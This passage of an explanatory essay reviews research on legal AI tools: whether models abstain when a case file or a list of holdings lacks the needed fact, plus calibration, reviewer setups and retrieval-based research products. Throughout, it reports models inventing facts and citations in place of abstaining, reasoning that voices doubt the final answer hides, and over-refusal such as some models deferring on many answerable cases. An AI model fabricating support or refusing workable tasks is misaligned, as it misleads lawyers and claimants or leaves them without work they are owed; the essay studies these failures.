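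This is the most useful result for anyone who drafts from a case file. A reader can catch fabrication by checking statements one at a time, but whether a model should abstain depends on whether those statements together support the argument it was asked to make.

The tenant's complaint could go wrong in the same way. Suppose that in an earlier case a landlord was liable because he had not answered three written complaints from a tenant. A model could accurately describe that case, the leak, the plumber's invoice and the laptop, then conclude that this landlord is liable for the same reason. Each factual statement would have a source. The comparison would fail because the tenant's file contains no written complaint, but a reviewer who checks each sentence against the file could still approve the paragraph.

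A high faithfulness score therefore cannot replace an abstention test. GPT-4o-mini scored about 97% for hallucination accuracy in the workable tests but never stopped in the third test.

### Whether the failed abstentions were free of invention

In their discussion of errors, Zhang and colleagues write that even when models failed to abstain, the resulting arguments "do not exhibit factual misattribution or hallucination". That is true of the GPT-4o example, but their next example disproves it as a general claim.

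That example comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a *reasoning model*, meaning one trained to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In those steps, it wrote that it should first look for common factors and stop if there were none. It then wrote that "security measures" and "knew info confidential" were present in both the current case and the first precedent. The researchers had built the set so that the cases shared no factors, so each of these must be missing from at least one of the two cases. The paper acknowledges that the model asserted common factors, but doesn't withdraw the general statement.

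The three models that never abstained each wrote 30 arguments in the third test, and their hallucination accuracy was between 84.9% and 88.4%. With 36 supplied factors, that is 4 to 5.5 invented factors per argument, two to four times as many as the same models produced in the first test. GPT-4.1 may have misread some of the arguments, but it also read those from the first test, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

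Even GPT-4o's 99.2% average may understate its inventions. The paper doesn't specify whether the average includes the 26 sets in which GPT-4o correctly stopped and so invented nothing. If it does, the other four arguments averaged only about 94%, or roughly two invented factors each.

Failing to stop is a separate error from inventing facts, but it can lead a model to invent them. A comparison needs a shared fact, just as the tenant's complaint needed a date. If the file contains no such fact, the model may invent one.

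### Adding a reviewer

A follow-up, *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion* (Zhang and Ashley, 2025), divides the work among several roles, each played by a language model with its own prompt. A writer drafts the argument. A "factor analyst" compares it with the supplied lists and can stop the process, and an "argument polisher" improves the style without adding facts. The writer may revise the argument once, and then the analyst and polisher review it again.

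The follow-up used four models and 90 sets of each kind, with shorter cases of four to six factors. It also added a situation in which the precedents share factors with the current case, but the models should still stop because the wrong side won those precedents. The plaintiff, for example, would have to cite a case that the plaintiff lost.

| Model | Wrong side won: one model alone | Wrong side won: with reviewers | No shared factor: one model alone | No shared factor: with reviewers |
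|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 73% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 92% | 0% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 88% | 6% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 92% | 0% | 42% |

The reviewers clearly helped, but having two models argue against each other without a reviewer hardly did. This suggests that explicit checking matters more than the number of models.

GPT-4o's abstention rate was 86.67% in the first experiment but 0% as a single model in the follow-up, mostly because the prompts differed. The first experiment's prompt had a prominent rule for stopping, whereas the follow-up's basic prompt ended with a mild request to say so if a step had no valid argument. The follow-up also counted an abstention only if the output was the word "TERMINATE", which the printed version of the basic prompt does not include. The two figures therefore don't show a fall in ability, and the zeros aren't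 a fair baseline for the reviewers. They do show how much a measured abstention rate can depend on the wording of the prompt.

The factor analyst, one of the reviewers, was strictly instructed to count the common factors and stop the process if there were none, but with GPT-4o in every role it stopped in only 12 of 90 sets. It did much better when the wrong side had won, probably because that check only requires reading who won. Checking for common factors requires comparing two lists, and the argument under review may already contain a false claim that they overlap. Reviewing a finished draft may be a poor way to find out that it should not have been written.

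Even so, the reviewers reduced the number of invented factors. When there was no shared factor, GPT-4o's hallucination accuracy rose from 87.6% to 94.6%. For a set of roughly 15 factors, that means going from nearly two invented factors to fewer than one.

Zhang and Ashley don't report how often their system stopped when it should have argued. Factor use with reviewers was between 89% and 97% in the workable sets, so outright over-refusal can't have been common. The printed prompt also has a small flaw. It asks the model not to invent facts, but its sample answer gives the current case a factor, F12, that the sample case doesn't contain, perhaps because the researchers shortened the example for publication.

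### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models are worse than other models at noticing that a question has no answer. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises and some that lack a necessary detail. One question gives the dose per kilogram of a drug and asks how much to give a dog, but omits the dog's weight.

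To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared each of two reasoning models with the ordinary model it was made from. The training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on math questions that the researchers had made unanswerable by deleting the information that came before them. Raising one reasoning model's thinking limit from 512 up to 4,096 tokens made its answers to solvable questions more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

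A plausible cause is that developers train such models only on problems that have a correct answer and reward them for giving it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning often contained expressions of uncertainty that were missing from the final answer.

The trade secret experiment doesn't show the same drop in abstention among reasoning models. Its two reasoning models stopped in 17 and 7 of 30 sets, more often than most of the others. But the experiment wasn't designed to compare a reasoning model with its ordinary counterpart, and its prompt gave an explicit rule about when to stop. *AbstentionBench* also found that a system prompt describing when not to answer made both kinds of model abstain more often, without significantly increasing needless refusals.

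Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, trained an open reasoning model from the Qwen3 family on questions with missing premises. After training, its reasoning identified the gap in 77.8% of such questions, but its answer acknowledged the gap in only 63.6%. DeepSeek's failure in the trade secret test looks similar but may have a different cause. In the published excerpt, the model restates the rule but does not note that the cases had nothing in common, so it may have compared the lists badly.

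The proposed remedy is to make the model declare whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and stop if it isn't. After training in this format, models that noticed a gap abstained nearly every time. The training penalised abstaining on a solvable question but not giving a wrong answer. That scoring would need to change for legal work, because a wrong date in a court document is usually worse than an unnecessary blank.

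### What newer models do

The models in the trade secret experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Nobody appears to have published the same test with 2026 models. Demir's October 2026 test with missing holdings is similar but concerns legal authority. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest legal study on missing facts.

The researchers worked with Colorado's labour department on claims for unemployment benefit, where an official often has to ask for more information before deciding. Of their 250 questions, 56% lacked at least one fact needed for the decision. All the systems received the relevant law and official guidance. The first prompt asked for a "clear determination", and a second told the models to answer "Inconclusive" if critical information was missing and to say what was missing.

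| Model | Deferred when facts were missing: first prompt | Deferred when facts were missing: second prompt | Correct when facts were complete: first prompt | Correct when facts were complete: second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 44% | 84% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 | 15% | 65% | 90% | 88% |
| GPT 5.2 | 30% | 90% | 85% | 68% |

The researchers' first prompt invited a decision, which partly explains its low deferral rates. But people do write prompts like that, and the mistakes could harm claimants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Models had the most trouble noticing a gap when only one fact was missing, which is also the most likely situation in a carefully prepared file.

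The second prompt helped every model, but it also made GPT 5.2 too reluctant to decide, and its accuracy on complete cases fell by 17 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step under the same instructions raised that accuracy to 87% but reduced its deferral rate on incomplete cases from 90% to 57%. This fits the *AbstentionBench* result, although here the extra reasoning came from a prompt and not from training.

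Afane and colleagues got the best balance between complete and incomplete cases with a checklist. Their system extracts the legal requirements from the guidance, then looks for a fact that meets each one and quotes the passage. A separate reviewer checks the result before any decision. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system was right on 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. Without the reviewer, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70%. This reviewer may have done better than the factor analyst because it works from a list of requirements before there is a decision to defend, but the tasks and models also differ.

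The researchers wrote the test questions by removing facts from complete cases, and they acknowledge that real files are messier. For example, a tenant's note that the landlord "heard about it" suggests the landlord had notice but doesn't say when, and it could wrongly pass a checklist.

Training can also make a large difference, even to small models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a model with only three billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger models, or better. It also reports that stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at handling them. According to *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), a single example is enough to change when a reasoning model declines to answer. If the behaviour changes that easily, an office that has tested its drafting tool should test it again whenever the supplier changes the model.

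How a system abstains also matters. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. The reply "I cannot give legal advice about housing law" avoids stating a false deadline, but it also leaves out safe guidance on what to do next. The stock phrase in the trade secret test has a similar weakness, since it states that the cases share nothing but not what kind of precedent would help. For the leaking ceiling, a useful abstention would name the missing date and suggest where the tenant might find it.

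## A test with the correct legal authority removed

The trade secret test had 30 sets of cases in which a model should have stopped. Demir's October 2026 experiment used 1,670 such questions to test mostly newer models. The questions concerned court decisions rather than the facts of a dispute, but as in drafting, a model without the right item could either report that it was missing or use the nearest substitute.

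### Five holdings and a sixth option

American judges often follow a citation with a short note in brackets, beginning "holding that", about what the cited court decided. In *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021), Zheng, Guha and colleagues turned these notes into CaseHOLD, a set of more than 53,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question shows a passage from a court opinion with the note removed, followed by five holdings. One is the holding the judge wrote, and the other four come from other citations. Software chose those four for their similar wording to the correct holding, excluding near-duplicates.

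In one example, the passage comes from a dispute over restaurants using the name Del Monico's, and the judge is discussing whether the name confused consumers. The right holding concerns a company that registered a name confusingly similar to another firm's trademark. One of the wrong holdings concerns a government that failed to buy insurance. A law student who tried the task got 94% right.

Demir added a sixth option to each of CaseHOLD's 5,314 test questions, stating that none of the listed holdings was the one the judge gave. In 1,670 of them, chosen at random, Demir replaced the right holding with a similarly worded one from another case, which made "none" the correct answer. The other 3,644 kept the right holding. The replacements resembled the right holding about as closely as CaseHOLD's own wrong options do, so they did not stand out.

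In one altered question, a judge cites *In re Bernal* in declining to create a remedy that looks fairer in hindsight. The holding that replaced the correct one is about claims raised and remedies pursued too late. All six text-writing models in the study chose the replacement.

The study has no human score for the altered questions. The law student's 94% comes from the original task, which only requires picking the best of five holdings. Rejecting all five is harder, because the question doesn't include the cited case and the passage may not show exactly what that case decided. A careful lawyer might therefore make some of the same errors.

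### Models that return a probability for each option

Six of the ten models were generative and answered by writing the letter of an option. The other four were *decision models*, a type that the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026 with a model called Jev. A decision model reads a situation, a question and a list of options, then returns a probability for each option without writing anything (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *What Can't Jev Decide?*). Jev does this in about 0.2 seconds.

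Suppose a decision model gives the five holdings 8%, 4%, 35%, 3% and 2%, and gives "none" 48%. It answers "none", but the user can see that the third holding came close. The user can also set a stricter rule, such as sending a question to a person whenever "none" gets more than 20%. With a generative model, the user normally can't see the probabilities, as with the tenant's missing date.

A decision model cannot invent a holding, because it can only choose from the list. But *Jev in Medicine* (2026) points out that Jev has to choose something even when every option is wrong, unless the list includes an option to abstain.

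### What the ten models did

| Model | Type | Right on the original questions | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
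| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The generative models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the altered questions. Jev did so in 30%, the lowest rate of the ten, but it also abstained on 26% of the questions that had a right answer.

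Demir also tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model not trained for the task. It chose a wrong holding in 22% of the altered questions, less often than Jev, but it abstained on 58% of the answerable ones.

A fairer comparison holds over-refusal constant, which is possible because users can adjust a decision model's threshold. When pplx-decider's threshold was set so that it abstained on 4.2% of answerable questions, the same rate as Gemini, it recognised 57.7% of the altered questions, compared with 62.2% for Gemini. Gemini also did better than the other three decision models on this comparison. Jev's 30% therefore reflects greater caution, not a better ability to distinguish altered questions from answerable ones.

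The usual score for that ability, called AUROC, is the chance that a model gives "none" a higher probability on a random altered question than on a random answerable one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Jev scored 0.78 and pplx-decider 0.89, although pplx-decider chose wrong holdings almost twice as often. Pplx-decider tended to give "none" a higher probability on altered questions, but "none" was seldom its most probable option, so a user would do better to set a lower threshold for acting on "none".

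How well a model found the right answer was also a poor guide to how well it noticed when that answer was missing. Gemini and pplx-decider tied on the original questions but were 19 percentage points apart on the altered ones. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, found a similar result when they replaced the right answers to medical questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell for 21 of 23 models. Jev recognised that the answer was missing in only about 70% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

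Demir tested mostly inexpensive generative models, at their lowest reasoning settings, so the range of 38% to 86% isn't an estimate for the best models available. Five of the six cost between 7 and 23 cents per 1,000 questions. The sixth, Gemini, cost 66 cents and was the most careful. It's unclear whether more reasoning would have helped. *AbstentionBench* found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. But when Yang and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B check summaries against a log, it rejected 95% of the out-of-date ones if it could reason first and 74% if it had to answer at once.

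### Why ordinary scoring rewards a guess

Demir explains the results partly with an argument from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. The paper compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so the student should always guess. Under this scoring, a model that writes "12 January" with a 4% chance of being right earns 0.04 points on average, while a model that leaves a placeholder earns nothing.

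Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose training methods and decide which models to release, so the tests favour models that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

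Giving a model documents to work from does not remove this incentive. If a search of the documents finds no clear answer, accuracy scoring still rewards a guess.

Scoring gives developers a reason to produce models that guess, but the argument doesn't show that scoring caused the results in Demir's test. Demir suggests that decision models behave differently because their training rewards probabilities that match outcomes. This explanation fits Jev, which TypeSafe trained this way, better than it fits GPT-6 Luna Decisions. GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose a wrong holding in 61% of the altered questions, not much below the 67% for the generative GPT-6 Luna.

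The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. These models are no longer the newest, but they were not cheap, so overconfidence is not limited to the low-cost models in Demir's test.

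### How sure a system should be before it answers

The right amount of caution depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose an unnecessary review does 1 unit of harm and a wrong answer does k units, and let p be the probability that the model's answer is right.

If the system gives the answer, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the average cost is k(1 − p). If it abstains and sends the question to a person, the review is unnecessary only when the answer would have been right, so the average cost is p. Answering is cheaper when

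k(1 − p) < p

k < p(k + 1)

p > k ÷ (k + 1)

This assigns no penalty to a necessary review, because somebody would have had to look for the missing item anyway. If every review carries a penalty of 1, whether or not it was needed, answering has the lower expected penalty when k(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 1 − 1/k.

| Cost of an error, in reviews (k) | Answer only above this probability | If necessary reviews also cost 1 |
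|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 83% | 80% |
| 10 | 91% | 90% |

The two versions differ a lot when errors do little harm and hardly at all when they do serious harm. Demir knows of no measured value of k for legal research and uses 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations.

The rule makes other simplifications. It treats every error as equally serious, although a false date of notice can make the tenant lose the case and a wrong colour for the laptop probably changes nothing. It also assumes that the reviewer always finds the truth, even after many needless queries.

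The formula also shows how small k must be for a guess to make sense. The most likely date of notice in the tenant's complaint had a probability of 4%. Setting k ÷ (k + 1) equal to 0.04 gives k = 0.04 ÷ 0.96, or 1/24. Guessing the date is therefore reasonable only if a false date in a court document does less than 1/24 of the harm of asking the tenant a needless question.

### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

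The threshold works only if p is accurate. *Calibration* is the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers an 80% probability, about 80% of them are correct.

Researchers measure this by sorting the answers into groups by stated probability, finding the gap between the average probability and the share of right answers in each group, and averaging the gaps, with larger groups given more weight. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, giving 60 answers a probability of 90% and the other 40 a probability of 60%, and that 75% of the first group and 60% of the second are right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points, or 0.09. Jev's calibration error in the test with the "none" option was 0.056.

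A generative model's stated confidence was much less reliable. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir had GPT-6 Luna state its confidence with each answer. When no holding was correct but the model chose one anyway, its stated confidence averaged 91%. The rule requires about that level when an error is counted as ten times as bad as a review, so it would have let many of these errors pass without review. The model's calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions.

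Good calibration doesn't make a model useful. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) notes that calibration is a property of groups of predictions and does not guarantee that any single answer is correct. The right holding was missing from 31% of Demir's questions, so a model that gave "none" a probability of 31% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but its predictions would not distinguish the questions that included the right holding from those that didn't.

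Calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested Jev on true-or-false questions whose exact probabilities were known. Jev's median score on one question format was 0.77 out of 1 and rose to 0.98 after a correction that treated some of its probability as an unstated "I don't know". An office that relies on a threshold should therefore check the probabilities on the kind of documents it handles.

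### A local model trained on Jev's probabilities

Many law firms cannot send client material to an outside service. Demir therefore tested whether a firm could train Qwen3-8B, which runs on a single workstation, to do the same job. Demir trained one version on Jev's probabilities for 10,000 questions, without the correct answers, which is a method called *distillation*. Another version was trained on the correct answers.

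| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.504 |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.025 |
| Trained on correct answers | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.023 |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.056 |

After about 90 minutes of training, the copy behaved almost exactly like Jev, including abstaining on a quarter of the answerable questions. It was better calibrated than Jev. The version trained on correct answers got 75% of all the questions right, compared with 64% for the copy, so distillation makes sense mainly when no large set of correct answers is available.

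That is usually the situation with case files, where someone would have to mark the missing facts by hand. But a copy made for that purpose would need Jev's probabilities on questions about case files, and it would also learn Jev's mistakes on those questions. Demir's results, which come from one training run per version, do not show how good those probabilities would be.

### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

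A second model can also help without any threshold. In an *agreement gate*, the system accepts an answer only when two models choose the same option, and sends every other question to a person. Demir tested this with Gemini and pplx-decider on 3,720 of the questions.

| | Wrong citations | Unnecessary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 18.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini and pplx-decider must agree | 9.4% | 12.7% |

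These are shares of all the questions, which is why Gemini's 18.4% is lower than its 38% on the altered questions alone. For every 100 questions, Gemini alone costs 18.4k + 3.0 units and the gate costs 9.4k + 12.7. The gate is cheaper when

18.4k + 3.0 > 9.4k + 12.7

9.0k > 9.7

k > 1.08

The gate is therefore worth using once a wrong citation is slightly worse than a needless look-up. If a wrong citation is counted as five times as bad, the totals are 95.0 units without the gate and 59.7 with it. The second model adds only about 1% to the bill.

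The 12.7% figure leaves out the reviews that were needed, so a lawyer would have more to review than that. Nearly a third of the questions had no correct holding to cite, and the gate let through wrong citations on at most 9.4% of all questions. More than a third of the questions would therefore go to the lawyer without a citation, compared with less than a quarter for Gemini alone.

The break-even point of 1.08 also depends on how often the correct authority is missing, which Demir set at 31%. If it were missing less often, the gate would stop fewer errors and hold up more good answers, so each error would have to do more harm for the gate to be worthwhile.

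The gate missed about half of Gemini's wrong citations because pplx-decider had chosen the same wrong holding. Each question offers four or five wrong holdings, so two models with unrelated errors would choose the same one much less often. Models learn from much of the same text, so the same lookalike holdings probably mislead them. For *In re Bernal*, a gate built from any two of the six generative models would have approved the wrong holding. Three of the four decision models chose "none", so pairing a generative model with a decision model would usually have caught the error.

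### From missing law to missing facts

Models very likely take the nearest substitute for a missing fact as well. When GPT-4o used the day of collection as the date of sale in a contract, it made the same kind of mistake as the models that chose the lookalike holding for *In re Bernal*.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) also provides some direct evidence, from a test of three commercial products that answer questions from uploaded documents. For 18 of the 1,000 questions, the documents turned out not to contain the answer. Over three runs, CustomGPT.ai's product answered those questions 17% of the time, OpenAI's 22% and Google's 98%, although the prompt for Google's product included instructions for declining. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. Eighteen questions are too few to show whether its product differs from OpenAI's, but the gap between those two and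 Google's is too large to be chance.

Many of those unsupported answers were still correct, including 33 of the 53 from Google's product, because the questions were about public facts that a model could have learned in training. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) therefore does not treat every verdict given without evidence as a clear error. Gemini also picked the right legal holding 74% of the time when Demir gave it only a case's citation, without the passage. But a model's training data won't include the date a particular tenant phoned a landlord, so the model could guess that date correctly only by luck. Do Rosario and colleagues expect that a product that never declines to answer will invent facts when it works from private files, though they did not test this.

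The biggest difference is that a draft has no short list of options. Every question in Demir's test included a reminder that the answer might be missing. A model writing the tenant's complaint gets no such reminder and can write any date. Software can create a list for a single fact by showing the model every date in the file and asking which, if any, is the date of notice. ContractNLI is an existing test of whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, found Jev cheaper and faster on it than nine language models, but less accurate than the ones that run on a provider's servers. A list would not stop an embellishment such as "essential for work", because it doesn't answer any question the model was asked.

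Even with a list, the wording of the option not to answer seems to matter. Yang and colleagues let Jev say that a question could not be "determined reliably" and pass it to a stronger model. Jev took that option on 1.6% of real tasks, and on only 3 of the 40 tasks it got wrong. In Demir's test, a slightly later version of Jev chose "none" for a quarter of the answerable questions. The tasks also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

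Demir tested one way that legal authority can be missing, in which a similar authority replaces the correct one. Authority can also be missing because a later court overruled the case or because the case comes from the wrong jurisdiction. Facts can be missing in at least as many ways, as the tenant's date of notice shows.

| What the file contains | Likely error in the draft | Better response |
|---|---|---|
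| No date of notice | An invented date | A placeholder |
| A note that the landlord "took weeks" | "In mid-January" | Keep the vague wording and ask for the date |
| Two messages that give different dates | One of the dates, without comment | Show both and ask which is right |
| A summary that is older than a newly found phone log | The date in the summary | Use the log and correct the summary |
| Nothing, because the tenant never told the landlord | A date for something that did not happen | Ask whether the tenant gave notice at all |

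Out-of-date summaries are a particular problem for decision models. Yang and colleagues gave Jev a log of people joining and leaving projects, with a summary that left out the latest change. Jev repeated the outdated information in 61% to 100% of the questions that offered it as an option, depending on the length of the log and the number of changes. Its confidence was almost useless for detecting these errors (AUROC 0.53, compared with 0.83 for mistakes it made without a summary). If a lawyer's chronology is older than the phone log, raising the confidence threshold will not reliably keep the old date out of the complaint.

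## Legal research tools and automatic checkers

Lawyers often work with far more text than a model can usefully read at once. Many legal products therefore search a large collection first and give the model only the passages that look relevant, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. Vendors have also promoted it as the cure for invented content. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that it reduced hallucinations in a Westlaw research tool "to nearly zero", according to Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*

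### From search to sentence

A typical system works in four steps:

1. It splits the documents into passages and converts each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. It converts the user's request in the same way and looks for the closest passages, often alongside an ordinary keyword search.
3. It ranks the results and keeps the best few.
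4. It puts those passages into the prompt with the request, and the language model writes an answer.

Retrieval changes what the model reads, but nothing in the four steps compares the finished sentence with the passages.

The search can find the wrong passage. When Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated idea with a similar name. A poor search can also make a fact in the case file look missing. If the search overlooks the tenant's phone log, the system may ask for a date that the file contains, or invent one.

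The search can also return a relevant passage that is incomplete. For example, it might return the line "I told him on the 12th" from the tenant's email without the line above it, which shows that the tenant meant the boiler. For a file as small as the tenant's, the simplest fix is to skip the search and give the model the whole file.

Even when given good passages, the model can add material from its training. In Vals AI's test of research tools, *VLAIR* (2025), ChatGPT sometimes replied that it could not find a judgment or law but still answered from its training.

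Finally, the model can find the right passage but misread it. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in what they created in the online game Second Life, but the passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. A draft would make the same mistake if it presented the plumber's statement about the bath seal as the landlord's admission.

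### The Stanford study of 2024

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, wrote 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so they could not later keep only the questions that the products answered badly. The questions included bar exam problems, points on which courts disagree, simple facts about cases, and 22 questions with a false premise. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put the questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4, which was given no documents, and they graded the answers by hand. Another grader independently graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

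An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement (*incorrect*) or if it was true but cited a source that did not support it (*misgrounded*). For example, a correct statement about same-sex marriage is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Refusals and answers without proper citations counted as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, ignoring incomplete answers |
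|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without documents | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

The last column shows hallucinated answers as a share of accurate and hallucinated answers combined. On that measure, only Lexis+ AI was clearly better than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI searched only guides written by the company's own lawyers, so it seldom gave a full answer, which kept its overall hallucination rate low.

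Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave more opportunity for an error in each answer. If errors depended only on length, the 21% for Lexis+ AI would rise to about 31% at Westlaw's length, which would explain only part of the gap.

Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of Westlaw's. In 61% of Westlaw's, the model made a reasoning error that a better search engine would not have fixed, often when it had already retrieved relevant documents.

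Even this definition of hallucination is too lenient in one respect for drafting from a case file. A correct statement of law without a citation is only incomplete, but a date of notice with no support in the file is a fabrication even if it happens to be right.

### The vendors' replies, and what has been tested since

Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the study, which covered only one of its products, Ask Practical Law AI. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reported the company's complaint that this was the wrong tool for researching cases and statutes. The complaint was fair, but the company had refused the researchers access to the right tool three times. It granted access after the study appeared, and that tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

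Thomson Reuters also replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Mike Dahn, its head of Westlaw product management, wrote that the study included types of question that the product rarely or never received. Magesh and colleagues agree that they did not estimate the error rate for everyday use. They chose hard questions to see whether retrieval had solved the problem. But errors were also common on general research questions, and even 90% accuracy leaves about 10% of answers inaccurate, which is well above "nearly zero".

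LexisNexis replied that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". This means each link leads to a real document. A misgrounded answer can satisfy that promise, because the cited case exists but does not support the sentence. The company also said that a second-generation product had addressed many of the problems.

LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* reports that both companies have since launched new assistants, Lexis's Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw's CoCounsel in August 2025. The 2024 percentages are therefore not a reliable measure of what a lawyer can buy now.

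Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the newer Vals AI test included none of the market leaders. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, so the published results probably make the market look better than it is. Lawyers and librarians graded answers to 200 questions without knowing who had written them. The three specialist products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. The specialist products averaged six points more than ChatGPT for their sources. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 69% overall, compared with 74% to 78% for the four products, so a tool's errors are best judged against the errors lawyers make.

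Some of the evidence on the newer Westlaw tools comes from courts. In April 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel in *U.S. v. Farris*, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). Demir mentions an October 2026 case in which someone admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the usual problem as a reasonable-sounding answer that cites a real case for something not in it. These accounts don't establish how often such errors occur.

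### When the passages cannot answer the question

When a model makes an error after retrieving passages, it may have misused good passages, or the passages may not have contained the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separate these cases by labelling a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer to the question. Labelling does not require knowing the right answer, so it can happen before the model writes anything. A language model prompted to do the labelling agreed with human judgements 93% of the time.

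On this test, the tenant's file is sufficient to answer "What did the laptop cost?" but not "When did the tenant tell the landlord?" A search engine would still find passages that seem to answer the second question, because the notes mention the landlord hearing about the leak and the invoice has a date.

Large models of that period, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, usually answered well when the passages were sufficient. When the passages were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10% of questions wrongly when it had no passages and 66% when it had insufficient ones. Presumably, having relevant-looking text makes an answer seem more likely to be right.

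This is a reason not to give a drafting system loosely related documents in the hope that more context is safer. Joren and colleagues also combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when the model should abstain. Among the questions it did answer, the share answered correctly rose by a modest 2 to 10 percentage points.

### Matching quotations and pointing to passages

The most dependable check on a draft is a program that searches the source for the exact words inside each pair of quotation marks, ignoring differences in spacing and line breaks. It needs no language model, and it would have caught all four phrases that the Mississippi restraining order wrongly quoted from House Bill 1193.

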